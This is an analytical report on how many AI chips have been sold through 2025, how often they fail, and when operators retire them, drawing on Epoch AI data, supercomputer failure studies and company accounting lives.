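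Even the disclosed number is ambiguous, because "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the date could be the end of December or early February. Epoch AI suggests an error of about 10% from this ambiguity. Less is known about Amazon's other chips. Estimates for its older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips in 2024 range from 200,000 to 1 million, though each has only about 30% of the speed of a Trainium2. The dataset leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025.

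Estimates for AMD, like those for Nvidia, start from revenue, but AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together. AMD said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, but it gave no such figure for most quarters of 2025. In the second quarter of 2025, AI chips could have made up 25% to 40% of its $3.24 billion in data center revenue, and the price of its MI325X chip could have been $10,000 to $20,000. Combining these ranges, the highest estimate of the number of MI325X chips is more than three times the lowest.

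For Huawei, the dataset relies on other analysts' volume estimates. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips for 2025, and the investment research firm Bernstein expected 700,000. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, though it may cover only chips that China made without imported parts. Epoch AI uses 800,000, mostly because SemiAnalysis gives more detail than the others, and converts this to 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval looks too narrow, because it gives less than a 5% chance to a total as low as Bernstein's, which is a serious competing estimate. Bernstein's volumes convert to only about 390,000 H100e because it expected fewer of the faster 910C. In the notes to the data, Epoch AI warns readers not to take the intervals for Huawei's unit counts too literally.

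Cambricon, the smallest of the six, publishes the most useful number in its annual report, which gives 117,436 units sold in 2025 across all products. Subtracting an estimated 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, based on their revenue, leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s, its main AI chip. The 2024 figure of 25,000 is less certain because it rests on the assumption that all of that year's production was Siyuan 590s. It agrees with other reports, including one that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, bought about 20,000. Cambricon's largest customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, accounted for 79% of revenue that year. The Siyuan 590's speed is much less certain than the number sold.

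Epoch AI says it has the most confidence in its Nvidia estimates and the least in Amazon's. That made sense before Amazon gave a number. Going by the evidence for unit counts through 2025, a better ranking, from strongest to weakest, is:

| Designer | Main evidence | Weakest step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambricon | Published unit sales | Separating AI chips from others in 2024 |
| Nvidia | Reported revenue, plus two unit disclosures | Average prices |
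| Amazon | One unit disclosure for Trainium2 | Older and newer chips |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue and a cost model | Mix of TPU versions |
| AMD | One annual revenue statement | AI share of revenue in 2025 |
| Huawei | Analysts' volumes | No company figure to check against |

### Totals by designer

The next table adds up the quarterly estimates that Epoch AI generated in January 2026. It replaces the old Amazon number with the one Amazon disclosed, and uses the later method's number for Cambricon. All figures are in millions.

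| Designer | Period | Chips | H100e | Range for H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 2022 to October 2025 | 9.5 | 11.4 | 9.6–13.4 |
| Google | Late 2022 to early November 2025 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 2.2–4.1 |
| AMD | 2024 to September 2025 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7–1.4 |
| Amazon (Trainium2) | 2024 to 2025 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Huawei | 2024 to 2025 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Cambricon | 2024 to 2025 | 0.14 | 0.04 | none |

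For Nvidia, Google, AMD and Huawei, each range runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends of the separate 90% intervals. This is correct only if all the errors within a company run in the same direction. They partly do, because a price assumption that is wrong in one quarter is probably wrong in the next, but the true 90% intervals should be somewhat narrower. Amazon's range reflects only the 10% uncertainty about its announcement.

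The H100e column sums to about 17 million. In its July 2026 method, Epoch AI gives about 20 million for all sales through 2025. Much of the difference must come from Nvidia's sales in November and December 2025, which the January estimates didn't yet include. At the previous quarter's rate, those sales would add about 1.7 million H100e.

Both totals leave out several designers. Meta has deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own chips, most of them probably much slower than an H100. Microsoft has a chip called Maia, and Intel sells one called Gaudi but missed its 2024 sales target of $500 million. Startups such as Cerebras and Groq also design AI chips. Epoch AI guesses, based on fairly shallow research into each, that these companies' chips together make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI also excludes gaming GPUs, some of which people use for small AI jobs.

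Sales since then have been large enough to make the 2025 totals outdated. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs with 2 million H100e of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. That quarter's shipments equal about two-thirds of all the TPU computing power in the table.

### How fast the total is growing

In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the H100e sold in each quarter since 2022 and found that sales grew 3.3 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every 7 months (6 to 8). A newer analysis from 29 October 2026 found that new capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, when H100 sales took off after the release of ChatGPT, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every 9 months. An older Epoch AI series for Nvidia alone showed total computing power growing 2.3 times a year since 2019.

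Growth may have slowed further within the period since 2024, but Epoch AI finds that this slowdown is not statistically significant. It could also be a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

The interval of 2.7 to 4.1 reflects only how much the quarters scatter around the trend line, not errors in prices or product mix. A price error that affects every quarter equally changes the total but not the growth rate. An undercount of recent chips, however, lowers the estimated growth rate, so if the model has missed 15% of Blackwells, as Huang's figures suggest, growth through 2025 was slightly faster than estimated.

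These rates describe new sales. The cumulative total would grow at the same rate only if sales had grown steadily for a long time, and they haven't. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled during 2025, while the computing power added that year was 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. Tripling to 20 million H100e means that sales in 2025 added about 13 million. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, they will add about 33 million, bringing the total to about 53 million by the end of the year. This rough projection relies on rounded estimates, and it would be wrong by several million if growth in the last quarter departs from the trend.

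Epoch AI has kept adding data since July 2026 and last updated the sales dataset on 24 November. It has also introduced a second measure, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that, by this measure, capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times.

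## How often AI chips fail

Sales totals include chips that have since broken, so estimating how many still work requires a failure rate. Published rates vary widely. Replacement records from one American computing center imply that fewer than 1% of AI chips break each year, while an anonymous source in the trade press says they last three years at most. Much of the variation arises because people count different events as failures.

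### Failure rates, survival curves and censoring

The annual failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chip-years observed, where a chip-year is one chip in use for one year. Suppose an operator installs 1,000 chips and watches them for three years, and 60 fail at an average age of 18 months. The 940 survivors contribute 2,820 chip-years and the failed chips contribute 90, so the rate is 60 ÷ 2,910, or 2.1% a year.

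The 18-month average covers only the chips that failed during the three years the operator tracked them, so it understates how long these chips last. The other 940 chips lasted longer than three years, but the operator doesn't know how much longer. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving them out makes any young fleet look short-lived.

A survival curve counts each censored chip until its records end. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, calculates the share of chips that survive each period, counting only those still under observation, and multiplies the shares together. Suppose 2 of 100 chips fail in their first year. The operator installed 50 of the survivors later than the rest, so their records end after one year. Three of the remaining 48 fail in the second year. Two-year survival is then 98/100 × 45/48, or 92%. Dividing the 5 failures by all 100 chips would give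 a failure rate of 5%, and so 95% survival.

If the failure rate never changes with age, the curve has a simple formula:

share surviving after t years = e^(−rate × t)

If 2.1% of chips fail each year, 94% survive three years and the average life is almost 50 years. The three-year survival figure matches the operator's data, but the average is correct only if a 40-year-old chip is as reliable as a new one, and there is no reason to believe that it is.

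### The 9% figure from Meta's training run

A much-quoted failure rate comes from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 405B model. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for Tom's Hardware, relays the main numbers. A cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. GPU faults caused 148 of them and faults in the HBM caused 72. Scaled up to a year, that is

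(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1%

Shilov triples the annual rate to get 27% over three years. If the operator replaces every faulty chip, there would be about 27 faults per 100 positions in the cluster over that period, but only 24% of the original chips would have failed, because some of the faults would hit replacements. The article also gives GPU faults as 30.1% of the interruptions, although 148 of 419 is 35%. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the annual rate falls to 8.2%.

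A more serious problem is that the 9% is the rate at which a GPU, its memory or its links interrupted this one training run. Chips in a large run depend on one another's results, so a fault in one can stop the run, even if the same chip works again after a reset. The 148 GPU faults also include failures of NVLink, the connection between GPUs, which a badly fitted connector may cause. Meta could therefore have had to replace far fewer chips.

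### How many cards operators replace

Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, counted both errors and replacements on Delta, a machine that the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois runs for university researchers. Over 895 days, its 448 A100s logged 14,821 serious errors, and staff replaced four cards that would no longer start. Over 146 days, its 608 H100s logged 1,821 errors. Staff replaced two of those, because of memory errors that the chips' own repair mechanism had failed to fix. The replacement rates are:

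A100: 4 ÷ (448 × 895/365) = 0.4% a year

H100: 2 ÷ (608 × 146/365) = 0.8% a year

Six replacements are too few to show which chip is more durable. If they happened independently, the 95% interval is roughly 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100 and 0.1% to 3% for the H100. Even the top of the H100 interval is a third of 9%.

Delta's error logs also show that interruptions can be far more common than replacements. The A100's GSP, a small processor that takes over some of the driver software's work, failed 3,857 times. Such a failure almost always crashes the job running on the GPU, and staff must reset the GPU or reboot the server. These failures averaged about 3.5 per A100 per year, or 350% if expressed the same way as Meta's 9%, which is nearly a thousand times the replacement rate.

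Commercial data centers may put more strain on their chips than Delta, where A100s were busy 51% of the time on average and H100s 41%, and about three-quarters of the jobs used a single GPU. IBM's experience suggests a higher failure rate, though it is hard to compare. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers with eight GPUs each, and every failure was in a GPU, the rate is 3% to 7.5% per GPU per year. Any failures in other parts of the servers would lower that range.

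Other large studies focus on disruption. Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) covers failures in two research clusters, from hardware to system software, and ways to limit their impact. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, by Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, examines memory errors on Summit, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer with 27,648 Nvidia V100s. These errors are rare but always end the job. A stopped job or a memory error does not necessarily mean that a card has left service.

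Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* found no sign that Oak Ridge had to buy another 27,000 GPUs while Summit ran from 2018 to 2024. This makes it unlikely that nearly all the original GPUs failed within three years. A fifth of them could still have failed, since Oak Ridge could have replaced those with a much smaller purchase.

### Titan and the effect of age

The longest detailed record comes from Summit's predecessor, Titan, which Oak Ridge operated from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell et al., 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 chip-years of operation and found that reliability depended strongly on how well the cooling system removed heat. The K20X is a much older design than today's AI chips and has no HBM, so its failure rates don't apply directly to them. But Titan ran long enough to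 show how much a failure rate can change as chips age.

*GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* reports that the Titan supercomputer initially had about one GPU failure a week, compared with an expected one a day. With 18,688 GPUs, that is a failure rate of 0.3% a year. Failures began to climb in mid-2015, and at the peak Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. That is equivalent to 23% of its GPUs a year, but it overstates permanent failures because staff removed a card only after repeated errors, and one bad card could take its node down several times.

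The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card, and the processor itself was sound. Silver sulfide had formed on a resistor and broken the circuit. Staff couldn't easily repair the cards, and Nvidia no longer made them, so Oak Ridge replaced only the ones most likely to fail. Nvidia chose those cards with a model that used each card's age, location and exposure to heat. By July 2017, Oak Ridge had replaced 9,500 cards.

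The replacement GPUs failed in a different way from the originals, so putting both on one survival curve would be misleading. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) therefore analyzes only the "old batch", the GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these 19,319 GPUs, 4,220 failed, either through a memory error or by losing contact with the server's main processor. The other 15,099 (78%) are censored, meaning that no failure was observed. Both kinds of failure peaked when the GPUs were around 3.5 years old, and memory errors peaked again later.

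Only a few of the GPUs in the new batch failed, but Oak Ridge shut Titan down in the summer of 2019, so none of them ran for much longer than 3.5 years, the age at which failures in the old batch first peaked. The old batch had also looked very reliable early on. Delta's A100 record is short too, covering less than two and a half years. A low failure rate in young chips is good evidence about the next few months but weak evidence about their fifth year, especially if every card of a design shares the same hidden defect.

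A GPU's position in its cabinet also made a large difference to its survival. Each of Titan's cabinets held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered from below. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the old batch with a neural network, shows lower survival in the top cage than in the bottom one for both kinds of failure. A survival rate from one data center may therefore be wrong for another that cools the same chips differently.

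Preventive replacement makes the curves harder to interpret. The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that chips which leave observation would have failed at the same rate as those that stay. On Titan, staff removed the cards they expected to fail, so unless an analyst corrects for this, the rest of the batch will look too durable. Counting every removal as a failure would instead make the chips look too fragile. The records cover more than 30,000 GPUs for 18,688 positions, so Oak Ridge must have removed over 11,000, far more than the 4,220 old-batch GPUs that failed.

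### Titan's data in an economic model

Forecasts of AI's economic effects also include assumptions about chip failure. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in AI affects computing power, automation and economic growth. It reportedly assumes that chips disappear at a constant rate of 0.3 a year and cites Titan in support. At that rate, using the formula above, 41% of chips would remain after three years and 17% after six.

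Titan's GPUs did much better than that. Goedecke reads survival rates off a plot in the Titan study and finds that over 95% of the GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, the survival rate in that cage was above 90% for the best-placed GPUs and above 60% for the worst-placed. Even 60% survival over six years corresponds to an average failure rate of 8.5% a year.

The bottom cage is the most favorable comparison, so the whole machine is also worth checking. The table converts the published counts in this section to annual rates.

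| Chips | Event counted | Annual rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's H100s, 54 days | Faults that interrupted training | 9% |
| Delta's A100s, 895 days | Replacements | 0.4% |
| Delta's H100s, 146 days | Replacements | 0.8% |
| Titan, early years | Failures | 0.3% |
| Titan, at the peak | Nodes lost | 23% |
| Titan, whole life | Old-batch failures | About 4% |

The rate in the last row is 4,220 failures divided by 100,000 chip-years. The old batch's rate was somewhat higher, because the newer cards account for part of those years, but it was still far below 30%. At a constant rate of 0.3 a year, 26% of the GPUs would have failed in their first year, more than the 22% of the old batch that failed in all its time on the machine. Even in Titan's worst weeks, the failure rate was below 0.3.

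Assuming an annual loss of 30% might be defensible if the figure also covers working chips that owners replace because newer ones are more profitable. But that assumption should then be based on evidence about owners' decisions, and Titan's failure records provide little of that.

### The claim of one to three years

In October 2024, Shilov reported a much shorter lifespan. He quoted Tech Fund, an investor's social media account, which had quoted someone described as a principal generative AI architect at Alphabet. This person said that cloud companies keep GPUs 60% to 70% utilized for AI work, and that at that level a GPU typically survives one to two years, or three at most. Shilov said he couldn't verify who the person was, but thought the claim had merit because modern AI chips give off 700 watts or more. TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeats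 his article, so it adds no independent evidence.

Goedecke traced the quote and suspects that it came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders for interviews with investors. He argues that such interviews reward people for sounding confident, and that someone who knew Google's failure rate would probably have given it. The quote doesn't include the number of failures or the number of chips, and "lifespan" might have meant the time until Google replaces a GPU.

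The claim fits the data badly if it refers to physical failure. Even on the generous assumption that half of all GPUs survive for three years, a constant failure rate would be 23% a year. At that rate, Delta would have had to replace about 194 of its 448 A100s in 895 days, but it replaced four. Meta would have had about 560 GPU failures in 54 days, but it had 220 interruptions from GPU and memory faults, some of which may have needed only a reset. Delta's lighter use could explain part of its gap, but hardly a factor of almost fifty.

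Company statements suggesting that chips last longer are also weaker evidence than they appear. Goedecke cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization" and a February 2026 statement by the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, that AWS had never retired an A100 server. Google's claim, like Nvidia's about its older GPUs, covers only the chips that survived. The AWS statement is about servers, which can stay in service for years while technicians replace the GPUs inside them. These statements refute a strict three-year maximum, but they don't establish a failure rate.

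### Blackwell and the records operators hold

The studies above cover no chip newer than the H100, so using them to estimate Blackwell's failure rate is extrapolation. The best reason to expect a different rate is Blackwell's larger memory. The H100s on Delta averaged one uncorrectable memory error per gigabyte every 8.5 million hours, or about one every ten years for a 96-gigabyte chip. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, so at the same rate per gigabyte it would have one about every 3.4 years.

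Few of these errors would destroy a chip. The H100 replaces a faulty row of memory with a spare one or, if that fails, shuts down only the affected program. Cui and colleagues found that these measures dealt with 92% of uncorrectable errors. But the H100 has the same 512 spare rows as the A100 despite having 2.4 times the memory. Row repairs failed eight times on the H100s in 146 days and never on the A100s in 895 days. Whether Blackwell has the same weakness depends on both its memory and how Nvidia designed the memory repair.

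To calculate a replacement rate, an analyst would need to know how many chips an operator installed in each batch, and when and why it removed any of them. It would also help to know each chip's temperature and workload, and whether removed cards worked when tested later. The public statements from Google and AWS include none of this. But data from a single large operator could answer much of the question. If the operator tracked 10,000 chips for a year and 1% failed, the roughly 100 failures would be enough to estimate that year's failure rate to within about 20%.

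## When operators retire AI chips and where the chips go

On 21 September 2026, Google Cloud shut down the last Nvidia P100s that it rented to customers, about nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft had withdrawn the P100's successor, the V100, from its cloud a year earlier, eight years after launch, and both companies had dropped the older K80 about seven years after its launch. Zeoli (2026) collects these dates in the newsletter article *How Long Does a GPU Last?* and says that none of these retirements happened because the chips had stopped working. The chips may have stayed in use, since a cloud company can stop renting out a model and still run it internally or sell it.

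### The rule for retiring a working chip

An owner with power and space to spare should keep a chip running as long as

income from the chip > cost of power, space and upkeep

The rule leaves out the purchase price because the owner can't recover it by switching the chip off. The resale price matters if someone is willing to buy the chip, because it usually falls the longer the owner waits.

Under this rule, chips stay in service for a long time. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running an A100 at about $0.40 an hour, of which $0.05 is electricity and most of the rest is data center space. The chip rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. AWS charged $4.10 in 2020, so the rent has fallen by about 18% a year. If it kept falling at that pace from $1.30, the middle of the current range, it would reach $0.40 in about six years, when the design would be 12 years old.

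The calculation changes when a data center has no power to spare, because the old chip then occupies power that a newer one could use. The owner should keep the old chip only if

old chip's income − its running cost > newer chip's income on the same power − its running cost − its purchase cost

with every term expressed per hour.

Suppose a data center has 1,000 kilowatts for its chips, an A100 draws 400 watts, and a B200 draws 1,000. The site can run 2,500 A100s or 1,000 B200s. Rented at $1.30 an hour each, the A100s bring in $3,250 an hour and cost $1,000 an hour to run. The B200s use the same power and similar space, so assume they cost the same to run. A new B200, with its share of the server and network, costs $50,000 in this example, or $1.36 per rented hour over six years if it is rented 70% of the time (6,132 hours a year).

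| Situation | When to replace the A100s |
| --- | --- |
| Power to spare | Only when an A100 earns less than $0.40 an hour |
| No spare power, B200s already in a warehouse | When a B200 rents for more than $3.25 |
| No spare power, B200s still to buy | When a B200 rents for more than $4.61 |
| No spare power, no B200s for sale | Only when an A100 earns less than $0.40 an hour |

A power shortage therefore gives operators a reason to retire working chips, while a chip shortage gives them a reason to keep those chips in service. A chip shortage also raises the rental price of old chips. Each 10-cent increase in the A100's rental price raises the two B200 thresholds by 25 cents.

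Both forces have been at work recently. In December 2025, Kshirsagar argued that power limits would matter more, predicting that Blackwell would make H100s uneconomic in power-constrained data centers at any rental price. He cited hourly rents of $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, and called these little more than operating cost. But Zeoli puts the A100's running cost at $0.40 an hour, less than a third of its rent. That figure covers only power and space, so the real margin is thinner, but the rent would still have covered costs twice as high.

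H100 rents have since risen. According to Zeoli, the price of a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. In August 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029. For now, the shortage of chips seems to matter more than the shortage of power, but that could reverse quickly if chip supply caught up with demand.

The rule leaves out some practical reasons to retire chips sooner or keep them longer. Old chips complicate a fleet. Meta's engineers, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Meta's Heterogeneous Fleet*, say that adding five or six kinds of hardware a year makes it difficult to move work between machines, which leaves some of them underused. Software support also ends eventually. Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its CUDA programming software in August 2025. But some customers still need old chips. According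 to ServerNews, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said they can't move to Blackwell because newer AI chips give up numerical precision that certain scientific calculations require.

### How long a design stays at the frontier

Developers stop training the largest models on a chip design well before cloud companies stop renting it out. To measure how long designs stay at the frontier, Epoch AI matched its database of AI models with its database of chips and found the last top-ten model trained on each design. For five designs, starting with the V100, the median time at the frontier is 3.9 years and the range is 2.3 to 4.5 years. If the next designs follow the same pattern, a chip could spend about half its time in the cloud after its design has left the frontier.

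Seven older designs had a median of only 2.6 years. Epoch AI gives them less weight because developers used to spread frontier training over many kinds of chips. Developers trained about two frontier models on each older design, compared with about nine on each newer one.

The 3.9-year figure is imprecise because it comes from only five chip designs. If those designs were a random sample of modern AI chips, their full range of 2.3 to 4.5 years would be roughly a 94% confidence interval for the true median. Forecasts that use 3.9 years should therefore also test 3 and 4.5 years.

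The study also has a censoring problem like the one in failure records. Epoch AI excludes any design that trained a frontier model published in the last seven months, because developers may use it again. It chose seven months because 95% of past gaps between frontier models on the same design were shorter. The rule removed two of the 14 designs that had trained a frontier model, and excluding them probably makes the lifespans look too short.

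Missing data could also make the estimate too short. Epoch AI couldn't identify the chips behind 24 of 88 frontier models. It determined that 15 of these could not affect the result, but the other nine might. If one of the nine came out after the last known frontier model to use its chip, that chip's lifespan is longer than the study found. Epoch AI expects the effect to be small.

When Epoch AI counted all notable models instead of only the largest, the median for nine designs from the V100 onward fell to 2.1 years, with a range of 0.3 to 6.5. The broader count includes unpopular designs that trained a few models and then disappeared from the record. These designs lower the median, so it does not mean that chips lose their value for research after two years.

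### Accounting lives

Companies usually depreciate servers in a straight line, charging the same share of the cost each year of the accounting life. The lives they choose are close together:

| Company | Accounting life for servers |
| --- | --- |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers since January 2025 |
| Amazon | Six years, cut to five for some servers in January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Six years |
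| Alphabet | Six years in its accounts for 2024 |
| CoreWeave | Six years in its accounts for 2024 |

Meta lengthened its accounting life to 5.5 years. According to Feeley, who cites Meta's annual report, the change reduced 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to net income. Amazon shortened its accounting life in the same month, citing the pace of AI development. Feeley finds it telling that two such experienced operators reached opposite conclusions about similar equipment. But the changes brought the companies to within half a year of each other, and Amazon's covered only part of its fleet, so the two decisions are less contradictory than they seem.

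None of these numbers is a good estimate of when an operator retires a chip. They apply to servers and network equipment in general, much of which contains no AI chips, and a company can keep using a server after writing off its full cost. Removing chips from the stock at the end of their accounting life would already exclude the first A100s, which customers still rent.

Zeoli considers six years a reasonable depreciation period but objects to spreading the cost evenly. His example is an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server, network and storage, and rented 70% of the time at market rates. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. He assumes about $12,000 a year after that. The chip earns half of its six-year total of $101,000 in the first two years, but straight-line depreciation charges $6,667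 every year. A front-loaded method, which charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on, would start at $11,400 and end at $1,900, which would match the chip's earnings more closely.

The owner of that H100 recovered its price in about 17 months because they bought it when rents were at their peak. Recovering the same $40,000 would take about 3.3 years at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35, and five years at the October 2025 low of $1.70. A chip's actual lifespan therefore matters much more to recent buyers than to those who bought in 2023.

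Lenders are more cautious than accountants. Loans secured on GPUs typically run for three to five years, according to Zeoli, and end before the customer's rental contract does, so the lender doesn't need to know what a chip will earn in its sixth year.

### The dispute over short lives

Michael Burry, an investor who made his name by betting on a fall in the housing market, accused technology companies of stretching the accounting lives of their hardware. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, or about $59 billion a year (Ma, 2025, *What happens to old AI chips?*). A gap of this size could arise if companies bought $350 billion of servers and depreciated them over six years when the servers really lasted three. The annual charge would then be $58 billion instead of $117 billion. An investor who bets against technology shares gains if others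 accept Burry's argument.

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, has no such obvious stake. His *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years, compared with five to six in the companies' accounts. His main interest is competition. If cloud companies understate their costs, he argues, they can supply computing power cheaply to the AI developers they have invested in, and those developers can underprice rivals during the years when business customers are choosing a supplier. In his example, Microsoft spends $40 billion in one year on computing hardware. If the hardware lasts three years, it costs about $13 billion a year, but by spreading the cost over six years, Microsoft reports only about half that.

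His evidence for physical wear is the anonymous Google architect's claim, which doesn't fit the failure data well. His argument from obsolescence is better, since Nvidia's GB200 runs inference four to five times as fast as an H100. But a speed ratio alone doesn't determine a retirement date. If customers paid only for inference speed and a GB200 rented for $8 an hour, an H100 could still rent for $1.60 to $2.00. Its owner would have been wrong to expect $8 forever and might have paid too much for the chip, but would have no reason to switch it off unless a newer chip needed its power.

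Companies that own or rent out old chips have replied that the chips are still busy. When Garman said that AWS had never retired an A100 server, he explained that demand exceeded supply and AWS had essentially sold out. Amin Vahdat, who is responsible for Google's AI infrastructure, made the company's claim about its old TPUs and added that Google was turning some customers away. ServerNews suspects that both men were partly trying to calm investors. Their companies earn money from these chips and report higher profits if they depreciate them over more years. Old chips can also be fully used and still earn less, because a company can keep them busy by lowering prices. AWS cut its A100 prices by about a third in June 2025.

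Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, said in a podcast interview published on 12 October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier and that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs after fully depreciating them (Cheeky Pint, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). He has a large interest in GPUs holding their value, and in the same interview he also described a decision to spend $100 billion or more before he had seen the models it would pay for.

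Rental prices support his statement about the H100. The spot price, for chips rented without a long contract, was $2.75 an hour in mid-September 2026, and contract prices had risen by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026. But the spot price had been $3.60 in early 2025 and more than $8 in 2023, so H100 rental prices had recovered part of an earlier fall, during a shortage.

Alpine Macro, whose customers are investors, gives reasons why demand for old chips might last. According to Ma's article, the firm believes better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as when it was new. It also expects demand for inference to grow, and says inference can often use a larger number of older chips instead of the latest ones. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar point about software in November 2026, though Microsoft benefits from long accounting lives.

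On the evidence so far, a service life of one to three years is too short for the A100, which still earns well above its running cost after six years. It is still unclear whether the same is true of later chips, because the largest purchases took place in 2025 and 2026, and those chips won't be five years old until the next decade.

### What an outsider can learn about Meta's chips

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026), an accounting professor, tests how much can be learned from public data by using it to reconstruct Meta's fleet of AI chips. He published his assumptions in a spreadsheet. He chose Meta because it has said more than its rivals about how many chips it has, and because he considered its figures easier to interpret than those of companies that rent out computing power.

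He separates three questions that people in the dispute often confuse: whether a company spreads its costs over too many years, whether it spends enough to keep up with competitors, and whether its investment earns more than it cost to raise the money. The fact that an old chip still works doesn't settle any of them, and replacing chips quickly doesn't prove that the old ones have lost their value.

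Rajgopal also distinguishes several ways to value a chip. Historical cost is audited but becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper. Value in use is what the chip will earn inside the company. It is the right basis for deciding whether to keep the chip, but outsiders can't see it. Exit value is what a buyer would pay. It provides a check that doesn't depend on management's word, though the market for used AI chips is thin and a company like Meta doesn't sell its chips. Replacement value is the current price of the same computing capability, which outsiders can estimate only roughly.

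For someone counting chips, the useful part of such a reconstruction is the age of the fleet. Statements about purchases show roughly when chips arrived, and adding them up by year gives an age distribution. Removals are harder to see, though company accounts can offer a clue:

cost of equipment removed = cost at the start of the year + purchases − cost at the end of the year

Suppose a company starts the year with servers that cost $100 billion, buys another $60 billion and ends with $155 billion. It has removed servers that originally cost $5 billion, but an analyst can't tell how many of them held AI chips or whether the company sold or scrapped them. The number of AI chips removed could range from zero, if the servers were all ordinary ones, to 125,000, if they were all AI servers that cost $40,000 per chip.

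Write-downs are an even weaker signal. Under US rules, a company must write equipment down if it expects the equipment's use and sale to bring in less cash than its book value. Companies usually apply this test to groups of assets, so a group with profitable new chips can avoid a write-down even if it includes obsolete chips worth less than their book value.

Rajgopal argues that Meta should publish a fleet table that investors could audit. If the table listed purchases, removals and year of arrival for each chip model, a government could use it to estimate a survival curve for chips in service. The government would also need to know where the removed chips went.

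### Where chips go after removal

A chip that leaves its first job can go to several places, and most of them leave only private records.

| Destination | Typical record | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other work in the same company | Entry in the company's inventory | Any public trace |
| Resale | Invoice, plus a customs declaration if the chip crosses a border | Later sales and the final user |
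| Repair | Service ticket at the manufacturer or a repair shop | The chip's legal status and, often, its later location |
| Use for parts | Stock entry, if the owner keeps one | Which parts now sit in which machine |
| Recycling | Weight of the scrap | Number and model of the chips |
| Certified destruction | Certificate, sometimes with serial numbers | Independent proof that those chips were destroyed |

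Reusing a chip within the company is the cheapest option, since the owner doesn't need a buyer and can switch the chip from training to inference without physically handling it. No sale takes place, so customs officers and people who follow the used-chip market can't see the change.

Using chips for parts can make records inaccurate, because a technician may move a working processor or power component from one failed board to another. A record that tracks the board's serial number could then list a chip as retired when it still works, or as working when it has been scrapped. Recyclers keep even less detail, because they buy and sell by weight and have no commercial reason to record each model.

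Destruction certificates are more informative, but owners have less reason to pay for one when they retire an AI chip than when they retire a hard drive. An AI chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chip holds no customer data to protect, and many owners would rather sell it than destroy it.

Nobody knows how many retired AI chips are resold. An Nvidia spokesperson has pointed to a second-hand market for old chips, and Kshirsagar has replied that this market is too small to support chip lifetimes of five or six years. Neither said how many chips are sold. Kshirsagar's best point is that a buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, and the companies that have all of these are largely the ones that would be selling.

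The age of the world's chips puts a rough limit on how much resale can have happened so far. If sales of computing power grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, Epoch AI's recent estimate, and every chip lasts exactly six years, only about 2% of the computing power in service is more than four years old. Even if owners sold every chip at four years old, only that 2% would be second-hand. The second-hand share could become much larger by 2029, when the chips sold in 2025 turn four. Those chips total roughly 13 million H100e, nearly twice the total from all earlier years.

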